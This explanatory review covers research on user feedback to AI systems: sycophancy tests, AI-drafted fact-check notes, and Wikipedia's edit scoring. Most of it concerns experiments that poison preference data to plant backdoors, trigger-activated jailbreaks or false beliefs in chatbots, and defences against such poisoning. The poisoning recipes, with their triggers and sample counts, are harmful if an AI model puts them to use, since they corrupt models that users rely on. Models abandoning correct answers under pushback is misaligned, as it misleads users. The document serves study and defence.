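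Some tests count a changed answer as giving way even when the change is a valid correction. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 answers flagged under SycEval, a benchmark that uses scripted objections of increasing strength, and found that nine were valid corrections. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports two flaws in SycEval's design and argues that such design choices can affect the results as much as the models do.

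Even an objection without any evidence can be useful if the chatbot has room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, answered four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (word fragments) in reply, it abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, the figures were 13.6 and 43.2 percent. If a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

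change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The objection raises accuracy when the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, that threshold is 76 percent. The model started at 66 percent and gained 5.7 points. A model with the same k and c but an initial accuracy of 90 percent would lose about 8 points.

Making a model less likely to give way can also make it less likely to correct its own mistakes. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, so the trade-off may be less severe in normal use. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that developers should discourage models from changing their answers without new information, while preserving changes that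 follow relevant evidence.

A chatbot's apology in a conversation log is therefore weak evidence that the user was right. A reply that seems to agree with the user may even be disagreeing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when chatbots reply to false statements, they often mix in affirmative phrases and hedging, which obscures their disagreement.

### Volunteers correcting AI-written notes

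In February 2026, the social network X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its AI model Grok drafts a fact-checking note for a misleading post. Volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides which to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to May 5, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Its helpfulness score, based on X's own method, is higher for notes that appeal to people with differing viewpoints, so it measures broad approval rather than accuracy.

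About 40 percent of suggestions challenged a claim, and 21 percent were about whether the post needed a note. Almost half contained no link or anything else a reviewer could check. The system adopted 37.7 percent of suggestions that criticised sources and 31.3 percent of editorial ones, but only 1.2 percent of value judgements. However, the paper's abstract describes factual corrections and added context as the most likely to succeed. AI models classified the suggestions, though their labels mostly agreed well with those of two human annotators.

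The suggestions the system adopted most readily did not always raise the score. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that incorporated at least one suggestion. Scores rose more when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, questioned the need for a note or improved the formatting. Neither criticism of sources nor checkable evidence had a clear effect. This doesn't show that operators can skip checking evidence, because a popular revision can still be wrong.

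Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, also found that challenges were useful when AI gave the feedback and people made the revisions. They had 893 people write notes, gave them supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback from GPT-4, and asked them to revise. Among participants who engaged with the feedback, those who received counterarguments were the most likely to improve their notes, as judged by other people.

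People who rate Collaborative Notes tend to be experienced contributors. They had made 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83 percent had earned the right to write notes. Suggestions from more active raters preceded larger improvements, while those from people with extreme political leanings preceded smaller ones. How long someone had been a contributor made no clear difference. Active raters may give better advice, but they may also choose drafts that are easier to improve. X also tells contributors when it adopts their suggestions, and some may return to give the new version a high rating.

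Collaborative notes generally improved with revision, but only 1.8 percent reached helpful status, compared with 9.0 percent of notes written by people alone and 14.1 percent of those written by AI alone. Part of the gap is due to lack of attention, since the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human-written note had 23. The posts also differed, since 76.5 percent of those with a collaborative note had no other kind of note.

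The attention a correction receives is a poor measure of its quality. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo, a Chinese network where users can also attach corrections to posts. In *No Note Is an Island*, they report a correlation of only 0.068 between a correction's quality and the likes, comments and reposts it received. Four AI models also rated the corrections lower for quality than human judges did, especially on evidence and objectivity. An operator that used the models' scores as a cut-off would probably reject some good corrections.

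### Wikipedia's edit scores

Wikipedia's volunteers have used machine learning to judge one another's corrections for over a decade. *PreCall* (2019) reports that English Wikipedia receives more than 150,000 edits a day, and they go live before anyone checks them. A service called ORES began scoring edits in July 2015. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) reports that it grew to cover 42 languages. *ORES* (2019) describes how a program can submit an edit and receive a prediction of whether it is damaging, with a confidence level. A separate score estimates whether the editor acted in good faith. For example, a newcomer who adds a true fact but breaks a table has made a damaging edit in good faith.

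ORES only scores edits, and the volunteers who build tools with it choose how high a score must be before a tool flags an edit. Even a fairly accurate model can produce many false alarms. If 5 percent of 150,000 daily edits are damaging, a tool that catches 80 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the good ones would flag 6,000 damaging edits and 7,125 good ones. Reverting every flagged edit automatically would therefore undo more good edits than damaging ones, whereas a person reviewing each flag could keep most of the good ones.

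The errors also affect some editors more than others. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that ORES is biased against unregistered and inexperienced editors. In its own sample, the average predicted chance that an edit was not damaging was 56.7 percent for first-time editors, 58.4 percent for unregistered ones and 72.1 percent for registered ones. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, but the training method may also contribute. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) explains that the models are trained partly on edits by established editors, which the developers assume are not damaging.

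*ORES-Inspect* (2024) helps people look for such errors among 35.6 million edits from 2019. Its users examine edits that ORES marked as damaging but nobody reverted within a year, which are likely false alarms, and edits that ORES passed but someone reverted, which are likely misses. A person still has to judge each one, because a bad edit can go unnoticed and an editor can revert a good one. The same problem affects the Wikimedia Foundation's newer models for predicting whether an edit will be reverted. If experienced editors are too quick to undo newcomers' work, a model trained on their reverts may learn the same bias.

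Rejecting a good edit can also drive away the editor who made it. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, linked a sharp fall in newcomer retention to stricter quality control and to the algorithmic tools editors used to reject contributions. The evidence is observational and predates ORES, so it can't show how many people ORES has driven away. Developers have since used ORES in tools for welcoming newcomers as well as for catching vandalism. Because ORES scores damage and good faith separately, a volunteer can find a newcomer who broke a table by accident, repair it and explain what went wrong.

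## Experiments that plant malicious feedback in training data

Wikipedia's volunteers have to guess whether a damaging edit was malicious. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by planting malicious feedback themselves. They train one model on clean data and another on data that includes the planted feedback, then compare the two models.

Many of these attacks use a trigger, a word, phrase or topic that sets off the unwanted behaviour. The model behaves normally without the trigger, and security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring more than how often an attack succeeds, including how well the model otherwise performs, how much data the attacker has to poison, and whether the effect survives further training. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance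 intact is especially worrying because the operator could run its usual tests, find no problem and release the model.

### Attackers who write whole examples

The most powerful attacker writes the answers as well as the label. This could be someone who contributes to a public dataset that companies download. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) simulated such an attack on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on a larger collection of comparisons derived from Reddit votes. The attacker wanted a chatbot to praise or disparage one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and added comparisons that rewarded the desired opinion. These were equal to 4.6 percent of the HH-RLHF data and 1 percent of the Reddit data.

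The poisoned reward models for HH-RLHF scored an answer with the planted opinion above a good original answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a clean reward model. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72 percent, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the poisoning.

Further training then amplified the preference. The chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot learned from those picks. Suppose 5 percent of answers mention Coca-Cola and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance that at least one of the 32 mentions it is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81 percent, so a rare remark becomes common after one round. After three rounds, the attack had worked in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone, meaning that the planted opinion was spreading and appeared in roughly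 a tenth of answers or more. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot praised each of the six targets in at least 95 percent of its answers, often when the question had nothing to do with them, which users would probably notice.

The attacker had also poisoned the example answers that the chatbot learned to imitate before the reward model was used. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted opinion unless most of them contained it. An attacker who can poison only one of the two stages is therefore much weaker.

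Models also differ widely in how easily they pick up a planted preference. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 downloadable models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They rewrote the preferred answers in 3 percent of HH-RLHF to mention a target such as Tesla or immigration, and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. With the trigger, the share of Qwen1.5-14B's answers that mentioned the target was 82 percentage points higher than for a clean version, averaged over four targets. For Yi-1.5-9B, the increase was less than one point. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion.

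The planted behaviour can also spread to triggers the attacker never used. In another test, Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt and poisoned only the examples marked 2024 or 2025. A Llama 3 model's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts marked 2022 or 2023, about 27 for the poisoned years, and 28 for prompts marked 2026, which had not appeared in the training data.

### Attackers who change labels

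Someone with access to stored comparisons might be able to change which answer is marked as preferred but not the text of the answers. Fu and colleagues tested something close to this in a second attack, in which they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5 percent of the UltraFeedback dataset and added the trigger phrase to those prompts. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty fell by at most 12.

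In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a more limited attacker, who can only flip labels. They ask how few labels the attacker has to flip to make training produce a chosen behaviour. They analyse direct preference optimization in a simplified system, whose choices depend on a fixed list of features.

In that system, flipping a given vote changes the model's update by the same amount, whatever the model has learned by then. Suppose the model gives a 95 percent chance that answer a beats answer b. A vote for a raises the gap between their scores by 0.05 units and a vote for b lowers it by 0.95, so flipping the vote makes a difference of 1 unit. If the model gives a 50 percent chance, either vote moves the gap by 0.5, and the difference is again 1. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip in advance, and then has to find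 a set of flips that adds up to the right total.

Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants to hit the target exactly needs

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here ‖g‖ is how strongly the clean data would push a model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. If ‖g‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. g is the sum of the pushes from all the comparisons, so ten times as much data of the same kind would raise the minimum roughly tenfold.

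The real number may be higher, and sometimes no set of flips works. Deciding whether a working set exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Yang and colleagues proposed two approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and on features from the Reddit comparisons. The methods worked well only under certain conditions, such as when the effects of different flips did not overlap too much. In a real chatbot, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so an attacker couldn't plan as precisely.

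### Attackers with only a prompt and a vote

An ordinary chatbot user can ask questions and rate the answers, but can't write the answers or alter the log. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave roughly these powers to a malicious annotator, who makes harmful requests containing a secret trigger word and prefers the more harmful of two answers. The annotator's goal is a model that obeys any harmful request containing the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

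The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent of the data, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73 to 43 percent when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot required poisoning about 5 percent of the data, or over 2,000 comparisons. The attacker has less control at that stage because the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A narrower backdoor, which worked mainly on requests about murder, required 3 percent.

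Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developers used the same prompts in both stages of training. Their annotator also rated answers from a model without safety training, which often produces harmful answers that the annotator can reward. A member of the public using a finished chatbot first has to get it to produce a harmful answer.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to plant malicious feedback. The attacker words a request so that the chatbot produces either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random, and the attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false one. If the chatbot never produced the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, a thumbs-up would teach it little. The model Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer in 47 percent of attempts, so an attacker would need about 210 requests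 to collect 100 false answers.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The training method, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one experiment, the attacker tried to teach the model that an invented animal called a wag exists. Hillel and colleagues tested the model by asking it to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, without using the attacker's wording. It chose the false one 5 percent of the time before training and 51 percent afterwards, or 65 percent if the attacker's requests had also included the test question. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

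Two other experiments planted false financial news and insecure code that doesn't check whether it is connected to the right server. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false news 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training, and the insecure code 53 percent of the time.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the effect of poisoning that a user would see. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model wrote the insecure code in 60 percent of its solutions, but returned to its original answers about wags and financial news. It still did so in runs with up to 5,000 examples, up to 40 percent of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model produced the false content in 16 percent of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing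 careless code, than to make it assert a new fact.

The gap makes sense because preference training changes how probable one answer is relative to another. Suppose a model would write "wags live in Africa" once in 10,000 answers and "wags don't exist" once in 1,000. If training makes the first statement a hundred times as probable and leaves the second alone, the false statement becomes ten times as probable as the other but still appears in only 1 percent of the model's answers.

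A later experiment found a similar gap when the attacker could supply whole examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training two models on HH-RLHF with 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned to make the models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked in 30 percent of tests on a Pythia model and 7 percent on a Qwen model, and the preference in the poisoned comparisons carried over only partly to new answers.

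The attacker's level of access makes a large difference. Hillel and colleagues also wrote the poisoned examples themselves instead of obtaining them through prompts and votes, again using 200 out of 2,000. The model then gave the false answer in 97 percent of multiple-choice tests and 93 percent of open answers.

The training method may matter just as much. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the invented animal with direct preference optimization. They report 11 percent on the multiple-choice test and 5 percent on open answers, but don't make clear whether the 11 percent is the final rate or an increase. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but on either reading the multiple-choice effect is several times smaller than KTO's rise from 5 percent to between 51 and 65 percent. The weakness therefore isn't unique to KTO, though other methods may not be equally exposed.

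### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Suppose a company trains on a million ratings. An attacker who has to supply 5 percent of them would need 50,000 false ratings. If a fixed number such as 250 is enough, one determined person or a small group that poisons data as a protest could produce them. A growing user base would protect the company only if the number of false ratings needed grows with the total.

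The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

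Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on example answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed. However, they did not test preference training. Their models learned to reproduce text the attacker had written, so the result applies more to false suggested corrections than to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

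Experiments on preference training give mixed evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback separately, using the fake financial news. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. The researchers conclude that the number matters most. But this was a multiple-choice test, and 100 in 10,000 is about 1 percent, a hundred times the share that 100 examples would be among a million ratings. For open answers about invented facts, the only run they report as working had both the most poisoned examples and the highest share of them, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

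Rando and Tramèr lean towards the view that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes through data with 3 percent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass through data with 5 percent, although the model was trained on poisoned prompts more often in total. This is weak evidence because training on one example twice is not the same as training on two different examples.

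Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.01 to 5 percent in a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share. They found that the logarithm of the success rate rises linearly with the share, and argue that even a little poison can therefore change a model dramatically. But their formulas suggest that small amounts have little effect. For Llama 3 with Tesla as the target, the formula predicts that Tesla will be mentioned in about 0.25 percent of answers with 1 percent poison, 4.5 percent with 3 percent poison and 79 percent with 5 percent poison. The formulas are only a rough guide, since the one for Qwen1.5-14B predicts 6.5 percent at a dose where the main experiment found about 65 percent.

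In theory, an attacker who adds comparisons has a harder task. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many poisoned comparisons it takes to train a model into a complete target behaviour. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that this number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. The calculation uses assumptions that favour the attacker, who is taken to know everything about the system and to be able to construct any comparisons they need. Nika and colleagues also found that direct preference optimization tends to stay closer to the model's starting behaviour under attack than training through a reward model does, increasingly so the further the target is from that behaviour.

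Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the attacker wants to change. Suppose the clean data contain 100 comparisons between two restaurants, and 70 of them favour the first. An attacker has to add 41 votes to give the second restaurant a majority. If the data contain 10,000 comparisons with the same split, the attacker needs 4,001. But if the second restaurant has just opened and nobody has rated an answer about it, a few dozen votes may be enough, however many ratings the company has on other subjects.

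Backdoors and invented animals are like the new restaurant, because the clean data contain nothing that contradicts the poison. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. By contrast, Nika and colleagues' attacker has to determine the model's behaviour everywhere, including where honest ratings are plentiful. If this explanation is right, a large volume of honest feedback protects a chatbot's general manner and its answers on popular subjects, but does little to protect its answers on obscure ones. None of these studies tested this directly by holding the poison constant and varying only the number of honest ratings about the same subject.

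### Would these attacks work on commercial chatbots?

Commercial chatbots are probably much larger than most of the models in these experiments, but size alone may not protect them. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in vulnerability between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and PoisonBench shows some model families becoming more vulnerable as they grow. Hillel and colleagues tried the first step of their attack on OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave the false answer in 43 percent of attempts, but they could not train it on their votes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies all the training examples and so has far more control than a person who taps a thumbs-up.

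A company may also give user votes little weight. Even at the largest weight Han and colleagues gave to hearts on Meta's chatbot, a 0.43-point drop in an answer's helpfulness score would cancel a one-point gain in its heart score. This protects the chatbot only if the helpfulness model gives the planted answer a lower score, and it may not do so for a plausible lie about an obscure company. Other developers' weights are mostly unknown.

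Some training uses no votes. In group relative policy optimization, the model tries a problem several times and a program scores the attempts, for example by checking the answer to a sum. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt, as long as the company runs the whole process itself. Programs can score mathematics and much of programming, but not qualities such as tact, so a chatbot trained on both votes and program scores would still be vulnerable to corrupted votes on questions of taste.

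Outsiders also don't know how a company filters feedback before training. Hillel and colleagues trained on all their poisoned examples, but a company might discard some. Two hundred votes from one account approving claims about the same unknown animal would look odd, though the same votes from 200 accounts might not. Fendley and colleagues note that many studies of poisoned data assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse against it. A member of the public doesn't know which ratings the company will use, or when.

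Later training may weaken an attack that succeeds at first. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, an attack that poisoned 8 percent of the data kept working through five passes of preference training. But those passes repeated the poisoned data, so they don't show whether the effect would survive a new round of honest feedback.

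None of these experiments attacked a live commercial chatbot through its feedback buttons. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers, and acknowledge that those companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. Outsiders could also find it hard to recognise a successful attack. Zephyr chose the fake financial headline 34 percent of the time before any poisoning, so a user who saw a real chatbot repeat a false headline couldn't tell whether malicious votes, a bad web page or an ordinary mistake had caused it. The company could compare the answer with those of earlier versions and search its logs for the votes, if it had kept them.

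## Experiments on detecting and resisting malicious feedback

An operator that suspects some of its feedback is malicious can try to remove the bad ratings before training. It can also use robust training, which keeps a limited number of bad ratings from doing much harm. To remove bad ratings, the operator has to identify them, and any filter will discard some good feedback by mistake. Robust training works without identifying them, but it usually weakens the effect of honest ratings too.

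### Six kinds of troll

Meta's SafetyMix benchmark measures how well filters work against trolls. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. It learned from simulated users, who each sent about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The other half were trolls, and each experiment used one of six types:

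- Ordinary trolls send ordinary messages and reverse 80 percent of the labels.
- Master trolls also reverse labels, but send messages that are hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
- Lazy trolls choose most of their labels at random.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to classify, and mark them all safe.

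To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the training messages into several parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the other parts and used it to predict the labels. The message filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. The user filter removes everything a person sent if too many of their labels disagree. The combined filter removes everything from the worst users and only the messages whose labels disagree from everyone else.

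The researchers then trained a classifier on the remaining data and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table shows its error rate and the rate after removing all the false labels and no others, which was possible only because the researchers knew which labels were false.

| Trolls | No filter | Message filter | User filter | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
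| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter matched or beat the other two filters against every type of troll. The user filter was too coarse on its own, because even an ordinary troll labels a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined filter found 83 percent of the bad messages from ordinary trolls, but 46 percent of the messages it removed were good. The classifier still improved greatly, since losing good messages did less harm than learning from reversed labels.

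All three filters made things worse against gaslight trolls, probably because most of the unsafe messages in the training data were now labelled "safe". A classifier trained on this data learns that such messages are safe, so the filter removes the labels of helpers who marked similar messages unsafe. Only 29 percent of what the message filter removed was troll data. Removing helpers' labels can't explain the user filter's result, because everything it removed was troll data and the error still rose to 38 percent. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty was the lack of correctly labelled examples of these hard messages.

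The experiments were small, with 200 training messages each, and the helpers never made mistakes. Real users do, so a filter would have more trouble telling the helpful ones from trolls.

### Using a person's record

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a score:

score = a × (trust in this message) + (1 − a) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

Trust in a message is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label. The operator chooses the parameter a, which sets how much the message itself counts, and removes messages that score below a cut-off.

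Suppose a is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.5. One message has a trust of 0.6, but the user's other messages average 0.2. Its score is 0.4, so the operator removes it, although the classifier rated the label as probably right. Another message has a trust of 0.4 and comes from someone whose other messages average 0.9. Its score is 0.65, so the operator keeps it.

With ordinary trolls, this method gave an error rate of 15 percent, slightly worse than the combined filter. With no trolls, the error stayed at 4 percent. But the method helped little against unsafe trolls, and with gaslight trolls the error was 30 percent.

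A good record also partly protects a patient attacker. At the same settings, someone whose other messages average 0.95 could send one with a trust of 0.1, and that message would score 0.525, just enough to be kept. The simulated trolls never did this because they misbehaved at the same rate throughout.

The researchers then checked the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of the human messages poor, and 42 percent of those (about 13 percent of all messages) were rude or inappropriate. Xu and colleagues reported that crowdworkers judged 33.6 percent of human messages bad in a larger sample.

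For the check, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The users had not labelled their own messages, so Ju and colleagues replaced the trust score with the output of an existing safety classifier. For various values of a, taking a user's other messages into account identified poor messages better than judging each message alone.

This shows that people who send one bad message tend to send others, but not that they give false ratings. Most users who abused BlenderBot 3 seem to have rated it fairly honestly. Xu and colleagues' filter is a more direct test because it worked on real ratings, but its gain of 1.3 points may have come mostly from removing careless users. Many people also leave too few ratings to have a useful record. Only 19 percent of the BlenderBot 3 conversations contained any rating.

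### When malicious feedback is rare

Half the users in SafetyMix were trolls. On most services the share is probably much smaller, so false removals can outnumber correct ones, as in the Wikipedia edit score example.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are malicious, and that a filter catches 83 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. It removes 83 malicious messages and 495 good ones, so about six in seven of the messages it removes are good. To remove no more good messages than malicious ones, the filter would have to flag less than 0.84 percent of the good messages.

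The filter may still be worth using for training, because it reduces the malicious share from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent while the operator keeps 95 percent of the good feedback. It would be a bad basis for closing accounts, because most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

The 495 good messages that the filter flags may also share a trait, such as their language. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 good messages are in Scots, which the classifier has rarely seen, and the filter flags 100 of them. It still flags only one good message in twenty overall, but the operator loses half of the good messages in Scots. The operator should therefore compare removal rates across languages and topics as well as check the overall rate.

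A person could review the 578 flagged messages before the operator deletes any. At one message a minute, this would take about ten hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000. But the review can't catch the 17 malicious messages that the filter missed.

Newer filters use other signs. *SAFER* (2025), for example, selects comparisons by the features they activate inside a reward model, and can remove or alter the comparisons that matter most for safety.

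### Correcting for random mistakes

An operator that can't tell which ratings are wrong may still be able to estimate how many are. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) uses such an estimate to adjust direct preference optimization.

Training normally assigns each comparison a loss, which is large when the model considers the recorded choice unlikely. Let ℓ(a) be the loss if the record shows that answer a won, and ℓ(b) the loss if it shows that b won. If a share ε of the labels are wrong at random, the method gives a recorded vote for a the loss

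[(1 − ε) × ℓ(a) − ε × ℓ(b)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.3, a vote for a therefore counts as 1.75 votes for a and −0.75 votes for b. Suppose 100 people all prefer a, but 30 of them click the wrong button. The recorded votes are then 70 for a and 30 for b. After the correction, a has 70 × 1.75 − 30 × 0.75 = 100 votes, and b has 30 × 1.75 − 70 × 0.75 = 0. The operator recovers the correct totals without knowing who made the mistakes.

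This correction works because the mistakes are spread evenly, but an attacker can concentrate them on one topic. Suppose the dataset contains only ten comparisons about a new restaurant, and the attacker flips all ten. The correction counts them as 17.5 votes for the false answer and −7.5 for the true one, which makes the attack stronger.

Other methods make training more cautious, so that the model doesn't commit fully to any one reading of doubtful data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested such a method on a health-care task with different amounts of noise. The most cautious setting scored higher than ordinary training when there was a great deal of noise (499 to 400), but lower when there was less noise (656 to 729) or none (781 to 877). An operator that guards against noise its data doesn't contain therefore gets a model that performs worse.

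### Limiting what an attacker can flip

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker chooses which labels to flip, up to K out of N comparisons. The operator knows K, or an upper bound on it, but not which labels were flipped.

They again study the simplified system from their work on attacks, in which the operator, like the attacker, can calculate the effect of a flipped label before training. Each comparison gets an impact score

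s = β × (distance between the features of the two answers)

where β is a training setting. The score is the same whichever answer the record shows as the winner, so an attacker can't lower it by flipping the label.

The operator then removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to guess which ones are false, and removes those where a false label would do the most damage. Training minimises

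(average loss over the remaining N − K comparisons) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, and θ_ref for their starting values. The second part is an optional penalty for moving θ far from θ_ref, and the operator sets its strength, λ. In a softer version, the operator keeps all the comparisons but gives those with the highest scores very little weight.

The guarantee compares this training with ordinary training on the full, honest data. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest score. Without the penalty, whichever K labels the attacker flips, the average updates under the two kinds of training differ by at most

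(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The first part limits the effect of throwing away data, and the second limits the effect of the flipped labels that remain. Yang and colleagues also prove that the two trained systems stay within a fixed distance of each other, however long training lasts. That distance is this limit divided by a number that measures how sharply the loss curves, so the guarantee allows a large difference when the loss is nearly flat. The penalty makes the loss curve more sharply, but it also pulls the system away from the result of honest training.

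Suppose an attacker can flip ten of 1,000 comparisons, the ten highest scores are each 2, and the next highest is 0.5. Under ordinary training, the attacker can shift the average update by at most 20/1,000, or 0.020. Removing the ten highest-scoring comparisons cuts this to about 0.005, but discarding the data may itself shift the update by up to 0.025. The total, 0.030, is higher than the limit without any defence, so the guarantee doesn't prove that removal helps. Removal helps if the discarded comparisons mostly agreed with the rest, because losing them then changes little.

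The guarantee also requires K to be at least the real number of flipped labels and training to stay within a limited range of its starting point. It covers only flipped labels, so it does not protect against an attacker who writes the answers.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons derived from Reddit, with 30 percent of the labels flipped. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. They measured the distance between each system's choices among 100 possible replies and those of a system trained normally on clean data, with 0 meaning identical choices. The random-noise method comes from *Provably Robust DPO*, and the researchers gave it the true share of flipped labels.

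| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the highest impact | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The random-noise correction was excellent against random flips but worsened the effects of both deliberate attacks. Removal worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that this method removes.

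The targeted attack, from Yang and colleagues' earlier work on poisoning, was designed to push the system in the opposite direction to honest training. Only 42 percent of the comparisons it flipped were among those with the highest scores, so removal discarded 27,768 honest comparisons and left the same number of false ones. Removal alone did slightly worse than no defence. The penalty provided most of the protection, and adding removal reduced the distance by a further 9 percent.

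WDPO, a method designed for populations whose preferences change, did better still against the targeted attack, with a distance of 0.103, but its distance was 0.096 even without an attack. The zeros for removal in the table apply only when the operator knows there is no attack. When the operator wrongly expected 48,000 flips and removed that many clean comparisons, the distance was 0.018.

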